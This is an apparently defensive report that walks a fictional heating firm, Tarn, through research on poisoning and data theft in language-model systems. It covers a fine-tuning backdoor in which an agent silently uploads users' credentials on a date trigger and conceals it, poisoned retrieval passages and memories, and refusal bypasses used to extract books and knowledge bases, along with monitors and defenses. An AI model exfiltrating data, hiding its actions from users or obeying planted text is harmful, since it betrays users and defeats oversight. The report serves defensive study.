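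Clarke and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect with bad behavior instead of a harmless one like answering in German. Their poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on the grading of small tasks, under a system prompt that asked it to. Developers use these "inoculation prompts" to tie a bad habit to the request so that it doesn't appear elsewhere. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3 percent for the untrained model. When only 20 percent of the examples were poisoned and the rest were the model's own answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. That model's rate was 4.5 percent under a normal assistant prompt, so a tester who used only normal prompts would have missed the problem.

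The clean data has to resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. This offers Tarn little protection, because a contractor who imitates its customer chats can rely on the real chats to provide the contrast. Tarn should therefore run any trial on the full mixture it plans to use. It could also remove features that mark where an example came from, such as a contractor's template. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but did not test it as a defense, though they found that removing the names from all the examples reduced the German to zero in each of nine settings. Their evidence comes from two small language models and a small image classifier. They nearly always fine-tuned the language models by training a small add-on to the weights, and they didn't test pretraining.

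### What the training run shows

In *SilentCall*, clean examples help the attacker in a different way, by keeping the backdoor hidden. Researchers at the company Armada acted as a publisher releasing a tampered agent for download. They generated about 9,000 software-engineering conversations in which an assistant runs commands, and made two versions of each. The clean version gave a year before 2026 in the system prompt. The poisoned version gave 2026 and added a command that uploaded the user's credentials, without changing the assistant's reply to the user.

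After fine-tuning on both versions, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the upload command in 99.6 percent of 1,000 test conversations dated 2026, and in 0.3 percent of the same conversations with an earlier date. It never mentioned the upload to the user. The original model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90 percent of its replies. The fine-tuned model learned this omission from examples in which the assistant didn't mention the upload, without any training aimed at concealment.

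To find out how many poisoned examples this takes, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B 161 times with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if the agent issued the upload command in at least 90 percent of triggered conversations. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49 percent of the data. Backdoors were often installed with about 1,000 or more, whatever their share of the data. As in the pretraining experiments with 250 documents, adding clean data did not protect the model.

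The backdoor stayed hidden more often when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. In that case, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor issued the upload command on at most 2 percent of untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The other 20 uploaded credentials more often in ordinary use, when somebody might notice. The clean examples probably matter because only they show the model that the year is relevant. With too few of them, it learns to add the upload command to any request.

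Developers watch a run's loss, a measure of its error on the training examples, but here the loss did not show whether the attack had worked. In one setting near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with losses within 0.007 of each other but attack success rates from 23 to 99.7 percent. Finding no backdoor in one finished model therefore does not show that the data is safe, because a second run on the same examples could install one.

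The figure of 750 comes from one command and one model, so Tarn should not treat it as a safe limit. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 90 poisoned examples among 3,000 benign ones gave a model a persona that appeared only when the trigger was present. A contractor who added a few dozen invented chats would have failed in the Armada experiment but might succeed in planting a simpler behavior.

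### Probing a finished model without the trigger

If Tarn knew the trigger, it could test the model by typing it in. Without the trigger, ordinary testing is a poor way to detect poisoning. Like the models backdoored in pretraining, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models in *SilentCall* matched the original on average across 18 standard benchmarks. Four of those benchmarks covered safety and factual accuracy, but they did not reliably distinguish the poisoned models from a clean model fine-tuned in the same way. The poisoned models scored higher on one of the four.

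The researchers had more success with three other checks, none of which requires the trigger.

| Check | What the defender needs | Result with the backdoor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights, and a way to recognize a bad command | Upload command on 2.1 to 4.1 percent of untriggered prompts | None in 12,000 trials of clean models |
| Comparing the weights | A clean model trained with the same recipe | Weights moved 2.2 times as far as the clean model's (4 billion parameters) and 1.5 times as far (8 billion) | Not measured |
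| Monitoring commands as the agent issues them | The agent's commands and conversations | Caught every upload command | 1.73 percent of legitimate commands |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At a high temperature, a backdoored model occasionally produces its hidden command without the trigger. The percentages in the table are for a temperature of 2.0. If each prompt at that setting has an independent 2 percent chance of producing the command, about 150 prompts give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the poisoned models produced the command on at most 0.6 percent of prompts.

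However, the researchers recognized the command by searching for an upload address they had chosen themselves. A defender who doesn't know what to search for would need software that judges whether a command is suspicious. The researchers suggest using their own monitor for this but did not test the combination. If that monitor flagged 1.73 percent of harmless commands here too, false alarms could be nearly as common as real ones. Someone would have to read the flagged commands, and could spot the real ones by the same strange address appearing repeatedly.

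The researchers measured how far each model's weights had shifted from the original by taking the largest gap between the two distributions of weight values. All fine-tuning shifts the weights, so this figure means little alone. The clean 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.028, about four times as much as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.0067. A defender therefore needs to compare against a clean model of the same size trained with the same recipe, and a dishonest publisher can misstate the recipe. The study appears to have trained only one clean model of each size, so its results don't show how often a clean model would look suspicious.

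The monitor is the most practical of the three because it needs no access to the model. A small classifier first labels each command safe, warning or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. A language model then reads the conversation around each critical command and checks whether the user's request justifies it. The classifier alone flagged 16.35 percent of legitimate commands, and adding the second step reduced that to 1.73 percent. At that rate, an agent that issues 10,000 legitimate commands a day would still cause about 173 false alarms. Using a smaller language model in the second step lowered the rate to 0.73 percent but let through two uploads that the classifier had caught.

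The monitor detected every malicious command in the test, but all of them were the same upload placed in different conversations. It is encouraging that the monitor's training data did not include that upload, but the test did not measure how well the monitor would detect a variety of attacks. A check at run time can act only after the backdoor has activated, which is early enough to stop the theft if the monitor holds the command until it reaches a decision.

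Auditors can also run open-ended investigations of a model. In an audit that Anthropic describes, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to commit overt sabotage and flagged neither of two benign ones. Two benign models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all innocent models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Anthropic concludes only that such an audit would catch a current model that was overtly trying to sabotage it, which does not cover a backdoor that activates only on a certain date.

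### Poison that exposes other people's records

The contractor might want Tarn's customer data instead of refunds. Someone who can add examples to a training set may not be able to read the rest of it, but the added examples can make the finished model reveal more about the other examples. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed this with attackers who could add data once, before training, and could only query the model afterward.

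One of their attacks aimed at membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given item was in its training data. Membership itself can be private, for instance if the data came from patients in a medical trial. Adding many copies of the target to the training set does not help, because the model would then have trained on the target whether or not it was there originally. The attacker has to make the original's presence affect the model's behavior as much as possible.

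Tramèr and colleagues first illustrate this with a simple classifier that labels an item by a majority vote of, say, its five nearest training examples. The attacker plants four copies of the target, two with the right label and two with a wrong one, plus an almost identical example with the same wrong label. If the target was in the training set, its own label is the fifth vote and the right label wins by three to two. If it was not, the near-copy's label is the fifth vote and the wrong label wins. The attacker can therefore tell from a single answer whether the target was in the training set.

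The approach also works on neural networks, though the results are less clean. On a standard collection of small images, the researchers planted 8 poisoned examples, 0.02 percent of the training data. This raised the share of training examples that the attack correctly identified from 7 to 59 percent, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. In a language-model experiment, they hid a random six-digit number, the same kind of secret as a customer's key-box code, in the training text. An attacker who ranked all million possibilities by the probability the model assigned them needed a median of 9,018 guesses to reach the right one. With 64 poisoned sentences in the training text, the median fell to 230.

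The attack had the most effect on examples that were otherwise the best protected, so Tarn can't assume that an unremarkable record is safe. But Tramèr and colleagues did not require their poison to look natural. An inspector could find near-duplicates with conflicting answers, and if a contractor had to disguise them, the attack might be less effective.

Companies that train a model together can use cryptography to keep their datasets secret from each other during training, but this does not control what data each company contributes. An attacker who supplied half of the training data could reduce the error rate of membership inference on all of the other party's records by a factor of eight.

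A model's publisher is in an even stronger position because it sets the weights before the buyer's data arrives. It could prepare them to memorize more of the buyer's fine-tuning data, then extract that data by questioning the buyer's chatbot. Researchers call this a privacy backdoor. A monitor that checks commands would not catch it, since it need not involve a bad command. Tarn would have to measure how much of its own data the finished model had memorized. *SilentCall* is a newer way to steal data, in which the agent uploads the credentials directly and does not need to memorize anything.

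Differential privacy is the defense with the firmest guarantee. It adds calibrated random noise during training, which limits how much any single record can change the finished model. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one. It also holds for any starting weights, provided that Tarn trains with software it trusts. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, though, and a code that appears in twenty chats gets weaker protection than one that appears in a single chat. Tarn's chatbot doesn't need the key-box codes, so deleting them from the old chats before fine-tuning is simpler.

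## Protecting the documents and memories a chatbot draws on

A model's weights change only during training, but Tarn Heating's staff edit its knowledge base every week, and a chatbot with a memory keeps adding notes of its own. An attacker who gets false text into the knowledge base or the memory can affect the very next answer without access to the training data, although Tarn can often undo the damage by deleting the text.

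### How a passage reaches the model

Before the chatbot can search a manual, software splits it into chunks, often of about a hundred words. A small model, the encoder, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. When a customer asks a question, the encoder turns it into a vector too. The system scores every chunk by how close its vector is to the question's, usually by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It then passes the *k* highest-scoring chunks to the chatbot's language model, where *k* is typically 3 or 5.

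Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what an attacker needs in order to exploit this. The attacker chooses a target question *Q* and a wrong answer *R*, and adds a set of planted texts *P* to the database *D*. The attack succeeds if

LLM(*Q*, top-*k*(*Q*, *D* ∪ *P*)) = *R*

*P* appears only inside the search, so a planted text can influence the answer only if it ranks among the *k* closest. Zou and colleagues call this the retrieval condition. The model must also answer *R* once the text is in its context. The attacker can't know which other passages will be there, so the researchers use a generation condition that can be checked in advance: a model that reads only the planted text should answer *R*. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success, because genuine passages in the same context may still lead the model to a different answer.

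A planted text must be retrieved for the question and must also lead the model to the wrong answer, and these conditions conflict. The text closest to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore put the question in front of a false passage of about 30 words that a language model had written. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, this combination produced the wrong answer 97 percent of the time. Copies of the question alone always reached the model but succeeded only 3 percent of the time. Texts tuned only to sway the model never reached it, and the wrong answer appeared 2 percent of the time. The false passages without the question took about half of the places in the context and succeeded 69 percent of the time.

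### Five planted texts among millions

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 target questions per question set and tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. The attacker in these experiments could not see the database or query the chatbot.

| Database | Clean texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 88 to 97 percent across eight models |
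| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 93 to 99 percent across eight models |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 89 to 96 percent across eight models |
| English Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 21,015,324 | 94 to 100 percent across three question sets |

An attack counted as successful if the chatbot's response contained the attacker's answer. When the researchers read the responses to one question set, the success rates they found ranged from 1 point higher to 5 points lower than the rates from this test.

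Five texts are about 0.0002 percent of the smallest database, and the attack worked just as well on one eight times larger. Clean text can't dilute this kind of poison because the model never sees most of the clean text. The planted texts reached the model's context for only 0.3 percent of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers. If Tarn tested its chatbot with questions the attacker hadn't chosen, it would find nothing wrong.

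The high rates are partly due to the set-up, though. The system fetched five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually read only poisoned passages. When the researchers fetched 50 passages instead, success on HotpotQA fell to 41 percent, which is still high given that the attacker supplied only a tenth of the context.

The other defenses tested were less effective. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97 to 87 percent. Deleting duplicate texts changed nothing, since the language model had worded each planted text differently. Filtering by perplexity, which catches gibberish, failed because the planted texts were fluent. A threshold strict enough to catch them also discarded a large share of clean text.

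### One planted passage

Later attacks used fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question, and its method became a standard comparison. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported success rates of 61 to 91 percent with one document that describes the wrong answer as the result of a recent correction. But they tested the attack on collections of only 115 to 9,139 clean passages, instead of millions, and on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

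*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), which provides the best evidence on stronger models, compared five ways of writing a single planted document, using only questions the system answered correctly without an attack. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a plain false statement succeeded 30 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the question set. A passage that presented the right answer as outdated and the wrong one as newly confirmed succeeded 69 to 91 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was most vulnerable to a blunt injected command, which succeeded 91 to 99 percent of the time. No attack succeeded more than 67 percent of the time on the older GPT-4o, so newer models aren't necessarily safer.

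These rates may overstate the harm. Zhurekbay and colleagues also counted any response that contained the wrong answer as a successful attack, even if the response mentioned that answer only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, separated answers that mention the attacker's claim from answers that endorse it, and found that which defense looks best can depend on which criterion is used.

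Simpler poisoning attacks work less well under realistic conditions. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split documents into 128-token chunks, which can cut a planted passage in half, and reworded users' questions. The best earlier attack succeeded 54 percent of the time against a system built on Llama 3, and rewording reduced the earlier attacks' success by a further 40 to 50 percent. The researchers then trained a small model to write passages that survive both changes. Its attacks succeeded 88 percent of the time, and rewording reduced their success by only 7 percent. A company that tests itself with an old attack could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

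### Defenses that act when a question arrives

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five published defenses against all five attacks. The table gives the results for the passage that presents the wrong answer as an update, averaged over three sets of 100 questions.

| Defense | Mistral-7B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77% | 84% |
| Reword the question before searching | 73% | 74% | 82% |
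| Tell the model to be skeptical of passages | 72% | 29% | 24% |
| Filter out passages that look inconsistent | 72% | 61% | 72% |
| Have the model check passages against its own knowledge | 51% | 65% | 6% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 23% | 18% | 22% |

Voting is the only defense that worked on all three models. The system divides the passages into groups, produces an answer from each group, and combines the answers, so one planted passage can spoil only one vote. With voting, the attack success rate never exceeded 44 percent for any attack or model in the test. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) points out that the method assumes honest passages outnumber planted ones. If all five passages were planted, for example, the attacker would control every vote.

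Checking against the model's own knowledge did best on GPT-5.2, but the tests used general questions whose answers a model may have learned in training. Tarn's warranty terms exist only in Tarn's documents, so the model has nothing to check them against. Voting could also fail at Tarn. If only one document gives the price of a valve, the other groups have no answer to contribute, and a strict vote could throw out the right one.

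Published results for filters are especially suspect. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 evaluations of defenses against this kind of poisoning. In at least eight, the planted passages contained the target question word for word, as in the original PoisonedRAG attack, which a filter could learn to spot. In five others, the poison was unusually long or repetitive. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from the original attack's passages, the search still fetched 93 percent of them, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19 to 76 percent.

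Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false positive rate for the defense as deployed. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, RAGuard discarded 9.8 percent of harmless passages, and a method that looks for contradictions between passages discarded 42 percent. Dahal and Xiong found that defenses can even cause the attacker's answer to appear in cases where it did not appear without them. Tarn could not learn from an attack success rate alone how many customers got a worse answer because of the defense.

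### False memories

An assistant with a memory writes part of its own knowledge base. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the assistant to save a false entry once, and the assistant recalls it in later conversations. Suppose Tarn's agent reads an email from a thief posing as a parts supplier, which gives a new bank account for urgent orders. The agent saves the account details. Three weeks later an employee asks where to send a payment, and the agent gives the thief's account number.

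According to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), the attack works only if the software that writes memories preserves the false information, a later question brings it up, and the agent uses it. Poisoning a document store does not involve this memory-writing step. The software often summarizes or rewrites, so the saved note may share no sentence with the email, and a search of Tarn's memory store for the email's exact wording could miss it.

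Attacks on agents' memory often succeed in laboratory tests. The best-known, MINJA, plants false records by asking ordinary questions, without access to the memory store. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports success rates of over 95 percent for saving the record and over 70 percent for the whole attack, but adds that a later paper on health-record agents described the test conditions as idealized. In tests of GhostWriter, an attack from New Mexico State University, agents saved about 98 percent of the false memories and later acted on about 60 percent, according to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50 percent for six classes of attack on two agents. Attacks succeeded more often when an agent read and wrote its memory more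 readily, and defenses built against prompt injection gave only partial protection.

Memory design also matters. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) ran 155 test scenarios, each spread over several sessions, on five memory systems. All five were susceptible, but the effects on later behavior varied substantially.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia said that researchers are still the main users of memory poisoning and that attackers haven't adopted it broadly. Marketers, however, have adopted it. Microsoft (2026) described web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email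 traffic, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses and some in health and finance. Free tools can generate the buttons.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants saved the entry. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some behaviors that people had reported earlier. The request arrives as if the user had typed it, so a defense that separates the user's instructions from outside text may let it through.

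Anyone can add to the knowledge base of a chatbot that searches the web. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder put one site's audience at under 1,000 visitors a day. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the sites may exist to influence chatbots, which they called "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers.

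A later audit found that chatbots supported false claims much less often. In April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation to four chatbots, repeating them to get 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the claim. The paper criticizes NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that repeated it. Nearly all the links came in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids and consider them a likelier explanation for the links than grooming.

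The two explanations overlap. In a data void, a Pravda page easily meets the retrieval condition because it has no competition, and the context holds no honest passage to contradict it. PoisonedRAG's texts also affected only a few chosen questions. The audit is good evidence that the network had not corrupted chatbots' answers in general, but it can't rule out that somebody was filling data voids on purpose. The audit was also small, and companies have since replaced the models it tested.

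The network's material has also reached training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found it in Common Crawl and reports that a major open-weight model could be made to reproduce some propaganda from the lab's audit almost word for word. This shows that the model had memorized some of the text, but not that it repeats the claims in answer to ordinary questions.

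### What Tarn can check, in order

Every attack on a document store begins with somebody adding text, so the first thing to check is who can write to the index. Besides staff and suppliers, that may include anyone who can put a file in a synchronized folder. Notes saved from one customer's chats should never load in another customer's. Restricting write access has not been tested as a defense, because the experiments assume the attacker already has access, but the reasoning behind it is sound except against an insider.

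Next, each chunk and each saved memory needs a label that records its source, who added it and when. Tarn's import software has to attach the label, because a forged passage can cite any authority. TechRadar reports that Forcepoint, a security company, proposes similar labels for memories, with a risk score that rises for phrases like "from now on" and for bank details. This too is mostly advice. Some researchers have built systems that rank passages by how trustworthy their sources are rated, but Kumar and Sahaym found that none of the defenses they surveyed both keeps a trust record for each source and defines how to update it.

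New documents should then wait in quarantine, outside the live index, until somebody has checked them. The waiting is untested, but researchers have tested automatic screening on entry, with poor results. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines an entry filter with trust ranking and voting. According to Kumar and Sahaym, the filter failed when the attacker stopped copying the question into the passage. A person at Tarn could instead ask the chatbot a fixed list of questions with and without the new document, and read every answer that changes. The list should cover the answers that would do the most harm if wrong, such as boiler pressures, the emergency number and bank details. For memories, *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks made when a memory is saved work much less well against anything subtler than a direct falsehood. Forcepoint suggests holding any memory that contradicts an existing one until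 the user confirms it.

Agreement between sources is the best-tested check, since voting relies on it. But the tested version counts passages, so 150 websites that republish one article would get 150 votes. Tarn should count sources instead, which requires reliable labels. For facts that appear in a single document, it can require a second person to approve any change.

If poison gets through, Tarn has to find and remove it. RAGForensics, a published method, starts from a known wrong answer and works back to the texts that caused it. Deleting the file may leave its chunks and vectors in the index, so Tarn should rebuild the index and ask the question again. It also has to delete any memories the chatbot saved from the document. These may be paraphrases, so the practical way to find them is by their source labels. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, delete any they don't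 recognize and clear the memory periodically. It also provides searches that security teams can use to find links containing words like "remember" and "trusted source". The searches identify people who received or clicked such a link, but somebody still has to open each person's memory to see whether the assistant saved anything.

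## Testing what a chatbot reveals when users ask for it

To poison Tarn Heating's system, an attacker has to get text into it, but to steal data they may only need to use the chat window. The chatbot's answers may contain text that the model memorized in training, passages from the knowledge base, or customer records that the system should never have fetched for the person asking. Each source needs its own test because each kind of leak is fixed differently.

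### Why models memorize some text

Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability it gives to each token that comes next in the training text. General knowledge is enough to predict most text. For example, a model trained on many service notes can predict that "the boiler lost" continues with "pressure". A phone number can't be worked out from general knowledge, so the model can predict it only by storing it. Repetition makes this more likely because every copy of a text pushes the weights the same way, while a text that appears once among billions may have little lasting effect. Larger models can also store more such details.

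*Leak It* (2026) measured how a model's size affects how much personal data it leaks. The researchers took 500 documents from the training text of two open models, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, each containing an email address or a phone number. They gave each model the text just before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations. Because models produce some common addresses in any context, the researchers also tried a lead-in from elsewhere. They counted a leak only if the right lead-in produced the exact address or number and the wrong one did not. Pythia-6.9B leaked data from 83 of the 500 documents and Pythia-2.8B from 64, so more than doubling the number of parameters added only 19 leaks.

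This attacker already has the text around the secret. At Tarn, that could be someone who knows a customer's name and address and types the opening of a service note so that the model fills in the key-box code. Other attackers can start with less. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested this by giving the open model GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times. On average over three runs, its replies contained 374 different addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron, which were in its training data. The researchers checked every address against that data, because a model prompted for an email address will nearly always write something that looks like one.

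### Book text from commercial chatbots

Pythia and GPT-J continue whatever text they receive. Developers train commercial chatbots further, to answer as an assistant and to refuse some requests, and this hides much of what the models memorized. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got around this in the ChatGPT of the time by asking it to repeat one word endlessly. After several hundred repetitions, it began producing other text, most of it nonsense but a small part copied from its training data. ChatGPT gave out training data 150 times as often this way as in normal use, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that summarizes the work.

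That trick no longer works, but later models could still reproduce memorized text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue word for word, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers tried many randomly altered versions of the request. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, to rule out chance matches. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

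| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Follow-up requests | Cost of follow-ups | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from one run, and the settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the models. It also shows an extreme case, because the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorized heavily. Even so, most of their experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10 percent or less. One romance novel, *The Duchess War*, yielded nothing from any model, perhaps because fewer copies and quotations of it exist online. A novel published after the models' training data ended also yielded nothing, as expected.

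GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues noticed that it sometimes complied with a request it had refused earlier, so one refusal is weak evidence that a text can't be extracted. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) removed the refusals by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, from summaries alone. Tarn's customers can't fine-tune its chatbot, but Tarn fine-tunes it on service chats, which might also weaken the developer's protections. Tarn should therefore test the model after its own fine-tuning and not rely on tests of the original.

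Developers have replaced these 2025 models, and the results may not hold for their successors. The bigger difference for Tarn is that a famous novel has many copies online, while a key-box code may appear in only one old chat. Without poisoned data, the attackers in the study by Tramèr and colleagues needed thousands of guesses to find a code like that, far more than a chat window normally allows. Tarn can copy the *Leak It* method, using lead-ins from its fine-tuning chats and wrong lead-ins as a control. Exposure, a measure that relies on planted canaries, can detect memorization too weak to show up in answers.

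### Copying the knowledge base

A model can reveal the knowledge base without having memorized any of it. A thief can ask a question that retrieves passages, then tell the model to repeat them. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this on 25 customized versions of ChatGPT (GPTs) whose makers had uploaded their own files. All 25 revealed text from those files, 17 on the first query and the rest on the second. The answers contained about 750 words of that text on average.

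To copy a whole store, the thief needs questions that reach all of it. Qi and colleagues asked the chatbot itself to suggest 100 questions, then used them to recover 41.7 percent of a 77,000-word novel from one GPT and 3.2 percent of a 1,569,000-word collection of new Wikipedia articles from another. The second percentage is lower mostly because the store was much larger. They recovered about 50,000 words of the Wikipedia articles, compared with 32,000 words of the novel.

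Later attacks use each answer to choose the next question. *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that starts from a single common word and requires no knowledge of the store's subject. A small model on the attacker's computer writes a question around the word, and the program adds an instruction to repeat the passages the chatbot retrieved. The program then picks new keywords from the answer. A keyword loses points when it keeps bringing up passages the attacker already has, and the attack ends when every keyword reaches zero.

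Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback-Guided Extraction of Knowledge Base from Retrieval-Augmented LLM Applications*, describe an attack that relies on neighboring chunks coming from the same document. Their program has a model guess what text comes before and after each stolen chunk, and uses the guesses as the next questions. A guess only has to be similar enough to the real neighbor for the search to return it. Occasionally the program asks about something unlike anything it has found, to avoid getting stuck on one topic.

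| Attack | Store | Attempts | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Maio and colleagues, stopped early | 1,000 passages | 300 | 20 to 56% |
| Di Maio and colleagues, run to the end | 1,000 passages | 4,305 to 9,805 | 79 to 96% |
| Jiang and colleagues, local systems | 100 passages | 200 | 60 to 81% |
| Jiang and colleagues, their own apps on OpenAI's and ByteDance's platforms | The same kinds of text | 200 | 71 to 89% |

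Each attempt by Di Maio and colleagues can take up to four queries, because their program tries another instruction whenever one fails. They also attacked only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues attacked stronger ones, including GPT-4, but their store held only 100 passages, so the 600 that their 200 questions retrieved, three per question, included many repeats. Neither experiment shows how fast a thief could empty a store the size of Tarn's, but both show that a thief who keeps asking gets more text. Di Maio and colleagues' program needed 11 to 15 seconds to write each question on modest hardware, so even the longest attacks would take only a day or two of computing, plus the time the chatbot takes to reply.

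Two obvious defenses did little on their own. When Qi and colleagues told a model in its system prompt not to repeat anything from the context, the share of text they could reconstruct fell from 88.9 to 87.6 percent. Combining that instruction with a change to how the model processes the order of its input lowered the share to 52.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues tested a filter that compares each answer with the knowledge base and blocks matching text. When they asked for the text in a slightly different layout, recovery fell by only one percentage point.

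### Slow leaks through ordinary questions

All these attacks include an instruction that a filter might recognize. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) instead used only natural-sounding questions, which their program steered toward topics it had not yet covered. They ran 256 questions against systems with several defenses. One set of input checks looked for suspicious intentions and keywords and warned the model. It blocked two earlier attacks completely, but the natural-sounding questions still got useful answers 59 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the knowledge base.

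The paper's efficiency score is the number of different passages the attacker obtained divided by the number the system retrieved across all the questions. It does not measure the share of the store that leaked. At the paper's usual setting of four passages per question, the system retrieves 1,024 passages for 256 questions. A score of 0.88 then means the attacker obtained about 900 different passages, less than 1 percent of a medical collection with about 112,000 entries. In a collection of only 1,270 entries, a score of 0.56 means about 570 passages, or nearly half.

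The stolen answers were paraphrases that shared little exact wording with the originals, so a filter for copied text had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues built a rival chatbot from answers to 512 questions, and it got 43 percent of a multiple-choice test right, compared with at most 3 percent for rivals built with the earlier attacks. Swapping some of the retrieved passages for irrelevant ones slowed the theft, but the protected chatbot then got none of the test questions right. Because a chatbot can't explain its documents without revealing their substance, Tarn should assume that anyone whose questions can bring up a passage will eventually have its contents.

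### Checking permissions before the search

*Securing the Agent* (2026) describes the basic flaw in retrieval, which ranks passages by relevance and not by who may read them. A search engine has no built-in way to tell a published boiler manual, which is safe to show anyone, from a staff memo, which is not. In a system that several companies share, one company's question can bring up another's confidential file because it scores highest.

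Suppose Tarn has a folder that only office staff can open, containing a memo on the largest discount employees may offer. The import software reads the folder through an account that can open everything, cuts the memo into chunks and stores them in the index. It doesn't copy the folder's permissions unless someone has set it up to. When a customer then asks what discount is available, the memo is probably the best match in the index.

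Tarn could tell the model never to discuss staff memos with customers, but the memo would already be in the context, and protecting it would depend on the model following that instruction. Using a second language model as a gatekeeper is not much safer. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85 percent accuracy on synthetic data for one such system, or about 15 wrong decisions in every 100. Ordinary software should do the check before or during the search by comparing each passage's label with the user's role, because a passage that never reaches the model can't appear in its answer, however the user phrases the question.

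*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists the usual ways to do this. Software can label each chunk with the people allowed to read it and search only the chunks the current user may read, keep a separate index for each group, or route requests through a gateway that enforces the rules. Separate indexes suit Tarn's manuals and staff memos, because the customers' chatbot then needs no connection to the staff index. A separate index for each of thousands of customers would be impractical, so their records need labels.

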